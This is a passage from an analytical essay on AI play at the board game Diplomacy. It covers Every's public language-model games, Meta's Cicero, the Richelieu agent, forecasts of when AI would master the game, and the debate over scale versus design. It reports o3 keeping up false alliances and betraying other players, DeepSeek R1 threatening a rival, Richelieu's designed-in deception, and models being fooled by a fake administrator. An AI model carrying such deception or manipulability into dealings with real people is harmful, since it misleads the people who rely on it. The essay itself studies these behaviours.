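The experiment also stopped before Diplomacy's hardest problem with trust begins. Mistral Small only had to change a label, not move a unit away from the Turkish border. Suppose Turkey's apology wins over Austria in the spring. By fall, Austria has seen whether Turkey left Serbia alone and has had time to ask Russia what Turkey promised it. Turkey then needs Austria's help again, perhaps after breaking part of the first agreement. A player can be very good at winning a single conversation and still be bad at this, because someone who also wants to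 win keeps checking its arguments against its moves. A better test would continue the game for several game years after the conversation and count how many centers Turkey kept.

### The public games of 2025

The same team had already run *AI Diplomacy*, a project of the newsletter and software company Every. It opened to the public on June 5, 2025, with live games on the streaming site Twitch. The project's leaders included Alex Duffy, Sam Paech and Tyler Marques, who all worked on the later study. Seven models played in each game, from a pool of 18 that included o3, three versions of Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek R1, and models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and others. A player could send up to five messages per negotiation phase, compared with about eight for Cicero in its five-minute periods.

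According to the launch text on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page, o3 was the big winner, "lying and backstabbing its way to victory," and Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Every's newsletter, as reproduced on ElevenReader, says that o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before attacking, and that DeepSeek R1 began one game with an unprompted threat to a rival: "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight."

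These stories may all be true, but the newsletter mentions dozens of games of up to 36 hours each, and people tend to remember the most dramatic moments of so much play. The launch text, which was announcing a new product, praises o3 but gives no count of its wins or lies.

Later measurements support some of the models' reputations. o3 had the highest average score in the benchmark, although its lead over the next five models could be luck. Most models came to rate the other powers as enemies as they gained supply centers. Claude Opus 4 was the only exception, which fits its reputation for choosing peace. The count of broken promises covered neither o3 nor Claude, so it can't confirm that o3 was especially deceptive or that Claude never betrayed anyone.

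In the headline of its account, Every claimed that the best models learned to lie, deceive and betray. Some strong human players say they lie sparingly, but both could be right about their own opponents. A language model that can be fooled by a fake administrator may also be fooled by a false promise, and the models have no reputation to protect from one game to the next.

Newer models have also played Diplomacy, but their results are harder to use. The website CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* table lists 15 models, led by Gemini 3 Pro with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 57%. These percentages can't be average shares of the points in games among the listed models, because the shares in a seven-player game always average 14.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's two-point lead over o3, a considerably older model, means little without knowing what the percentages measure or how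 many games they are based on.

### Agents built around a language model

Other researchers have used a general-purpose model as one part of a system made for Diplomacy. Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) designed Richelieu to work without the human game records that Cicero had relied on. The program guides an existing model, such as GPT-4 or Llama 3, through a fixed series of steps each turn.

Richelieu starts by working out who its likely friends and enemies are and what each of them wants. It then searches its memory for similar positions, checks how similar goals turned out, and settles on a short-term goal, such as containing a country that is growing too fast. The researchers included this goal-setting step because they found that language models tend to take immediate gains and neglect the future.

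Richelieu then negotiates. Before each reply, it answers a series of questions, including whether the other player is lying, what that player's real goals are and whether it needs to deceive them. It judges a statement by comparing it with the aims already inferred for that player, looking up similar cases and considering how honest the player has been so far. This process is closer to that of Diplomat, a 1980s program that tracked other players' loyalty, than to Cicero's, which included no separate judgment about lies. Because deception is part of Richelieu's design, any lies it tells aren't evidence that language models take up lying by themselves.

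Richelieu gains experience by playing all seven countries itself. It saves summaries of these games to its memory, including ratings of how well each goal worked. Guan and colleagues expect additional games to help less and less, because they add fewer new lessons and a search of a large memory may return several nearly identical cases. The approach avoids the language drift of earlier self-play because Richelieu learns by collecting notes, and its English comes from a model already trained on human text. It could still develop habits about when to trust a neighbor that are specific to games against itself, since all its practice partners reason the same way it does.

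Guan and colleagues report that Richelieu outperformed Cicero when the two played each other. That is impressive for a system that used no records of Diplomacy games, but it doesn't show that Richelieu would do better than Cicero in games with people. Cicero learned to predict its opponents from human games, so it would lose some of its advantage against a program that talks and plays unlike a person.

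Duffy and colleagues describe DipLLM, from 2025, as a language model with a small amount of extra training on Diplomacy. Like Richelieu, it does not test a general-purpose model on its own, and a better score for either system could come from the additions.

### Why a ranking of models can't be turned into a human level

The table sets the tests of untrained models next to one that nobody has reported running, a proposal on the prediction site Manifold.

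| Test | Opponents | Conversation | Games | People in each game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues, main experiment | Six copies of Devstral-Small | Yes | 20 per model | None |
| Duffy and colleagues, o3 and Kimi K2 | Six copies of Devstral-Small | No | 20 per model | None |
| Duffy and colleagues, persuasion | Six copies of Mistral Small | One turn only | 20 replays per method and model | None |
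| Every's public games | Six other language models | Yes | Dozens | None |
| Manifold's proposed test | People on webDiplomacy | Yes, if it follows Cicero's trial | 40 | Six, if it follows Cicero's trial |

Scores from games among models measure only relative skill. If every model in the benchmark, including Devstral-Small, became twice as good, the table might look exactly the same. A rating system like Elo has the same limit. It can place two groups of players on one scale only after members of one group have played members of the other, and no such games exist here.

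Cicero has played both people and programs, but its results do not reliably connect the groups. A language model that held its own in a game with six Ciceros might still do poorly against people, even though Cicero beat the average league player. A lone SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs, yet SearchBot ranked near the top of a website's players, while DORA was roughly average in its own group of people.

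It isn't clear whether results against six copies of Devstral-Small overstate or understate how well a model would do against people. Devstral-Small holds too often and gives bad orders, and people would punish a careless France much harder and unite against a leader sooner. But the newer models write far better English than Cicero and can explain a plan when an ally asks, which Cicero did poorly, so human allies might cooperate with them more readily than Devstral-Small did. Their tactics might then limit their results, because they have no planner checking their moves.

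### The missing test

Manifold's *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players* describes a suitable trial, in which language models would have to beat the average human score over 40 games on webDiplomacy by 2028. It cites Cicero's result as the template. The model may handle images or control a robot, but it must not have been trained specifically to play Diplomacy. Richelieu would be a borderline case, because its underlying model had no Diplomacy training but its memory was full of practice games.

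The standard is much lower than the one Cicero met. A model playing one seat against six people only needs to score above the average of 14.3%.

Manifold users put the chance at 61% in July 2025 and 56% in April 2026. It was still 56% in June 2026, according to a list of the question writer's markets on Accrue's *Manifold Creator* page. Only 12 people had traded by then, with play money, so one confident trader could have moved the price by several points.

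The price also depends on both whether anyone runs the trial and whether a model would pass it. A price of 56% would imply an 80% chance of a model passing a trial if traders thought a trial was 70% likely to happen, and a 56% chance if they thought it was certain. The cost of the model is unlikely to prevent a trial. Twenty benchmark games with o3 cost about $250, so 40 would cost around $500 if human games used similar amounts of text. Filling 240 human seats is harder. The organizers would also have to rebuild the harness for live chat and decide whether to tell people what they are playing against.

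Forty games would settle the matter less firmly than the question implies. DORA's average against people had a standard error of about 3 points over 50 games, which would be about 3.4 over 40. A model exactly as good as its opponents would pass half the time, and one with a true average of 12% would pass about one time in four. The question also doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a team that ran the series twice with an average-strength model would have a 75% chance of passing at least once.

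The organizers could fix most of these problems by choosing the model, the instructions and the number of games beforehand and publishing every result. With 160 games, the standard error would fall to about 1.7 points, and the model with a true average of 12% would have less than a 10% chance of passing. Humans would have to fill 960 seats, four times as many as Cicero's opponents filled in 2022.

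## How the forecasts scored and what commentators concluded

Forecasters didn't say which version of full-press Diplomacy they meant, so the same forecast can look years too pessimistic or still too optimistic. On a loose reading, a program only needs strong results in anonymous blitz games, which Cicero achieved in 2022. A strict reading requires it to match experts who know they are playing an AI, in games with long negotiation periods. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of that kind.

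| Forecast | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, recalling 2019: about ten years | About seven years too late | Open until 2029 |
| Branwen, June 2020: not much harder than the silent game | Right, but with no date to score | Open |
| Bachrach, February 2021: "early days" | No date to score; success came 21 months later | Fits the record so far |
| Kokotajlo, August 2021: 2025 | About three years too late | Too early, unless a program had the ability by then and nobody tested it |
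| Metaculus users: superhuman play, median December 2026 | Does not apply | Does not apply, since superhuman play is a higher standard |

Kokotajlo looks much more accurate than Brown on the loose reading, but he made his forecast two years later. Brown expected success to take ten years, and it took a little over three. Kokotajlo forecast it for 2025, about four years after he wrote, and Meta announced Cicero after 15 months. In both cases success took roughly a third of the expected time.

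Scott Alexander, a blogger who later worked with Kokotajlo on another scenario, used the loose reading in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). He praised the 2021 scenario as almost entirely right but listed Diplomacy among its few errors, because AI "first beat humans" at the game in late 2022, earlier than Kokotajlo had forecast. On the strict reading, Kokotajlo's forecast would instead be too early.

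The later games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* partly support each reading. Cicero usually won against people who knew they would face a program, but players had only ten minutes per turn. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has played Diplomacy in a tournament and online, wrote in *On the Diplomacy AI* that he did not expect the 2022 program to do well at a world championship with full-length turns. He wouldn't have been shocked if further work fixed this.

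Neither reading meets the conditions of the Metaculus question. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* (2022) noted that some people scored higher than Cicero, whereas the human world champion at Go would now lose 100 games out of 100 to the best program.

### The predicted routes

Each of the four people also said something about what success would take. These claims can be checked against Cicero's design, and may be right even if the forecaster's date was wrong.

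| Forecaster | Predicted route | What happened with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | New techniques, not just larger versions of old ones | Partly right: the team developed a new planning method but adapted an existing type of language model |
| Branwen | Progress in language models | Partly right: Cicero needed a pretrained language model, but also a planner |
| Bachrach | Progress in modeling other minds and in communicating plans | Partly right: messages conveyed plans, but Cicero modeled other players' moves and not their beliefs |
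| Kokotajlo | A large language model trained on the game by reinforcement learning, with many games against people | Mostly wrong: the language model learned by imitation, and recorded games took the place of live ones |

Bachrach welcomed the "spectacular new results" in the news story that USC ICT republished, but didn't say whether they had come sooner than he expected. Brown told No Priors that Cicero's success in passing as a person showed how much language models had progressed, especially in the previous couple of years. Brown had expected the longest wait, and his comment gives some support to Branwen's route.

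When a reader told Kokotajlo about Cicero, he admitted that things were moving a bit faster than he had expected, both in general and in Diplomacy. A little later, he wrote that success had come sooner but "in a less generalizeable way than I expected." In his scenario, progress at Diplomacy was part of a larger change in which language models learned to act by playing games, but Cicero's team built a good Diplomacy program without that change.

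In 2025, after Every's public games among language models, Kokotajlo wrote that those models were closer to what he had pictured because they were "just off-the-shelf" chatbots. He expected them to lose to human experts who knew what they were facing, but thought they would start winning after a lot of reinforcement learning on games against people. He also wrote that Cicero couldn't beat experts who knew it was an AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with Cicero's results in the later games.

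By 2026 Kokotajlo had given up on the route he had predicted, which he called "totally wrong." He told Collier that he had expected developers to combine two lines of research, the game-playing programs of the 2010s and language models, by training language models on games. Developers did combine reinforcement learning with language models, but they trained the models on problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

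He gave a reason only for video games, which he had also expected AI assistants to play. Processing the images is very expensive, and an assistant that can play Minecraft would bring in little extra money. Diplomacy needs no images, so only the point about revenue applies to it. Coding and mathematics are also easier to train on, because a computer can check many of the answers within seconds. A Diplomacy player learns whether its promises helped only at the end of a long game, and the result also depends on six other players.

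Diplomacy was a poor early sign of capable AI agents, because Cicero's success in 2022 had little connection to the agents that arrived about three years later. Forecasters who use a game as a stand-in for a broader ability also need to estimate how likely developers are to master the game without that ability.

### Did scale or design deserve the credit?

Branwen argued that Cicero was no great surprise to anyone who believed in the scaling hypothesis. In his view, GPT-3 and the no-press program that DeepMind described in June 2020 already represented most of the progress needed to play the full game, even though programs could not yet beat people at the no-press version. He thinks weak and strong players are close in ability, so a program that approaches the level of weak players will soon surpass most human players. He argued that people who expected a decade of work saw every obstacle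 but missed the overall trend, as experts in deep learning often do.

The reader who answered Kokotajlo's scenario with a list of predictions in 2021 also underestimated progress in mathematics, expecting the best models to solve only about 40% of MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2024. Google's Minerva model passed 50% in 2022. But Kokotajlo made errors in both directions. He told Collier that he had overestimated how fast companies would build new chip factories and how much AI propaganda would spread. These cases suggest that forecasters have underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated some effects outside the laboratory.

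Marcus and Davis drew nearly the opposite lesson, writing in Communications of the ACM that Cicero was "hardly a poster child" for making models ever bigger. People had designed its many modules by hand and created much of its training material specifically for it, including thousands of expert judgments of messages and artificial data to stop it from miscounting units. They also described the design as partly neurosymbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Cicero's planner, for example, works with orders written in the game's notation, and the language model translates between those orders and English.

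Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, argued with Branwen about this in an online thread. He wasn't surprised by Cicero either, but he credited the designers who had combined several specialized programs. He suggested that Cicero was a superhuman board-game engine with a voice synthesizer attached, though he admitted he might be underrating the achievement. He concluded that both theories could explain the facts and that neither had clearly won.

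Holtman already favored systems made of several parts. His *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) defined designs that combine reward maximization with other elements meant to keep an AI's behavior in line with human goals. In the thread, he added that engineers can test and understand separate parts more easily than one large network. His refusal to claim Cicero as a win for hybrid design is more persuasive because it went against his preferences.

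The size of Cicero's language model partly supports each side. The team needed a model trained on a huge amount of text, which was a product of scaling, but succeeded with one far smaller than the largest available. Branwen pointed out that Cicero's model would have been among the largest networks in the world three years earlier. That is fair for early 2019, since it had 2.7 billion parameters and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. But GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 65 times as many as Cicero's model.

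The planner is harder to classify as a success for scaling or for design, because both sides can claim it. Branwen counted its heavy use of computing power as scaling, while Marcus and Davis emphasized that people built it around the structure of the game. Brown's work on poker raises the same problem. He told No Priors that he had made his poker models about a hundred times larger over three years, then found that letting the program search for a better move during play helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. Search needs computing power, but someone also has to work out how to search, so the result can be credited to either scaling or design.

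Branwen also doubted that the other modules were critical, because by his count the filters removed only 15.5% of messages. That figure is hard to reconcile with the published results, in which the nonsense filter alone rejected 53% of candidate messages in Cicero's games against people. He may have been counting something else.

The best evidence for design is the team's finding that intents made messages fit the plan more often, without a larger model. However, the team didn't publish a matching test of a much larger model without intents. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to vary model size and design separately and see which mattered more in games with people.

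Branwen said that Cicero would be a victory for the hybrid approach only if it had used nothing that was unavailable in 2015. By the same standard, it would be a victory for scaling only if it had no hand-built parts. Branwen has a better point about predictions, since he had said in 2020 that negotiating programs would be no great step and Marcus had not, though Branwen gave no date. Mowshowitz sided more with Marcus because he thought how the team succeeded mattered more than who had said it would happen soon.

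### What later language models add

Branwen expected later developers to drop many of Cicero's parts without needing a major breakthrough. Holtman answered "We'll see," describing this as a claim that a single large network will always match a clever hybrid within a few years.

By 2025, general-purpose models could negotiate and finish a game without a planner, Diplomacy training or message classifiers. Marcus and Davis had doubted that much of Cicero's design would carry over to other problems, and these models did not depend on that design. This counts in Branwen's favor, because progress in general models had replaced much of the language work that Meta's team had done by hand.

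Later language models don't yet fully replace Cicero, since they still depended heavily on their harness and instructions, and nobody has reported a scored series of their games against people. On the day Cicero was announced or soon after, one commenter predicted that somebody would match it with a more general model "in the next year or two." Guan and colleagues came closest with Richelieu in 2024, but they built it for Diplomacy and reported its success against programs rather than people, so the prediction probably failed.

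If a general-purpose model beat the human average with only a simple harness, that would be strong evidence for Branwen's side. Marcus and Davis would have the better case if models that excel at coding and mathematics kept losing to ordinary players.

Branwen's theory implies that the progress of general models is the best guide to the next milestone, and that forecasters who rely on a list of missing components will predict it too late. Under Marcus and Davis's theory, a forecaster should ask whether engineers can divide the task into manageable parts and whether they have enough data. Marcus and Davis contrasted Cicero with AlphaZero, which learns board games entirely by self-play. AlphaZero could learn Go on a larger board with very little human labor, but retraining Cicero for a changed version of Diplomacy might mean waiting for people to play another 125,000 games. On this view, success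 at one task is little help in predicting when the next will follow.

### An easier game than it looked

Cicero's early success may also mean that people had overestimated the game's difficulty. One commenter slightly lowered their estimate of how hard full-press Diplomacy is, partly because expert-level play might not need much backstabbing. Another replied that every early milestone raises estimates of AI progress and lowers estimates of how hard the task was.

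The size of each effect depends on what the forecaster believed before. The table works through an invented case in which a forecaster in 2019 gave a 30% chance that shortcuts would be enough to play blitz Diplomacy well and, separately, a 30% chance that AI would progress unusually fast.

| Possible world | Chance in 2019 | Chance of success by 2022 in that world | Chance after seeing success |
|---|---|---|---|
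| Shortcuts enough, fast progress | 9% | 60% | 33% |
| Shortcuts enough, ordinary progress | 21% | 40% | 51% |
| Shortcuts not enough, fast progress | 21% | 10% | 13% |
| Shortcuts not enough, ordinary progress | 49% | 1% | 3% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of those products over all four rows, which is 16.4%. After Cicero, the chance that shortcuts are enough rises from 30% to 84%, while the chance of unusually fast progress rises from 30% to only 46%, so the forecaster has learned much more about the game than about AI. Different figures in the second column could reverse this result.

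Research on Cicero favors something like the version shown. Cicero did well while reasoning about conversation mainly in terms of the current turn, and it was worse than people at changing other players' plans. Jonathan Gratch, a USC researcher who studies negotiating programs, questioned in the USC ICT story how much its dialogue had contributed. He thought it seemed to be "saying a lot of crap," because experts had rated about 10% of its messages as inconsistent with its plan or the position.

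Mowshowitz thinks he would have called Diplomacy hard if asked in the abstract, but would have been much less skeptical had he known the details of the games. He found some parts surprisingly easy and others surprisingly hard, and changed his views very little. In his opinion, Cicero did not address the hardest problem, which is how a known program can make others believe that it will retaliate.

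Another commenter thought that explaining away each result like this misses a pattern. Chess, Go, StarCraft and Diplomacy had all looked like tests of something deep, and programs had beaten people at each without a full human understanding. If this keeps happening, people are probably overestimating the difficulty of the next test too, and should forecast earlier dates. The argument is reasonable for contests with fixed rules and a clear score, but weaker for open-ended work. A list of famous successes also leaves out the goals that researchers expected to reach by now and haven't.

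### A laboratory had to choose the game

Branwen said that, from a scaling perspective, the main surprise was that Meta had paid for the research for so long. Diplomacy is a niche game with little commercial value, so he saw no reason anyone had to solve it before 2030. By then, he guessed, a graduate student or hobbyist could solve it with a half-hearted effort. Mowshowitz agreed that the main news was that Meta had bothered to work on the game.

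A forecast of this kind has two parts. If $q_s$ is the probability that the first serious project starts in year $s$, and $F(d)$ is the probability that such a project succeeds within $d$ years, then the probability of success by year $t$ is

$$P(t)=\sum_{s\le t} q_s\,F(t-s)$$

if later projects are ignored. Meta's project took about three years, from 2019 to 2022. Had the same project started in 2022 and taken as long, it would have finished in 2025, and Kokotajlo's date would have looked perfect. Nothing about the difficulty of the game would have been different.

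Brown's account of the data makes the timing look even more accidental. He told No Priors that he had searched the internet for game records and found only one site, webDiplomacy, with a meaningful amount of usable data. Another popular site periodically deleted its records, and others refused to share theirs. Without the agreement with webDiplomacy, he said, the project "would've just never happened."

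His poker research is a more extreme example. The program that beat experts at six-player poker cost less than $150 to train, and Brown thinks someone who knew the method could have achieved a similar result 20 years earlier with the computing power available then.

Funding doesn't explain every forecast that was too late, though. Brown was already working on the project when he expected it to take a decade, so he knew that a well-funded laboratory was going to try. Unless he expected Meta to lose interest, his estimate was too high because the work turned out easier than he thought. The choice to fund it also wasn't pure chance, since laboratories tend to put money into goals that have started to look possible. DeepMind and the University of Montreal were also studying the game, and a US defense agency had its own program. A laboratory's decision to try is therefore some evidence that success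 is near.

For similar milestones, this means looking for teams, budgets and usable data as well as technical progress. Branwen gave the example of Settlers of Catan, which he considers an easy target, so for him the question is whether anyone will bother. He also saw that forecasters can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if a major laboratory tried, because research groups tend to bury their failures. Outsiders may never learn that a serious attempt took place, and the record will make such attempts look more successful than they are.

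Whether the Diplomacy forecasts came true on the strict reading now depends on the same kind of choice. Someone would have to recruit experts for games lasting weeks, tell them that one player is an AI, and publish the scores. If nobody has done this by 2029, the decade in Brown's forecast will end without a result, and it will still be unclear whether he was wrong about what programs can do.
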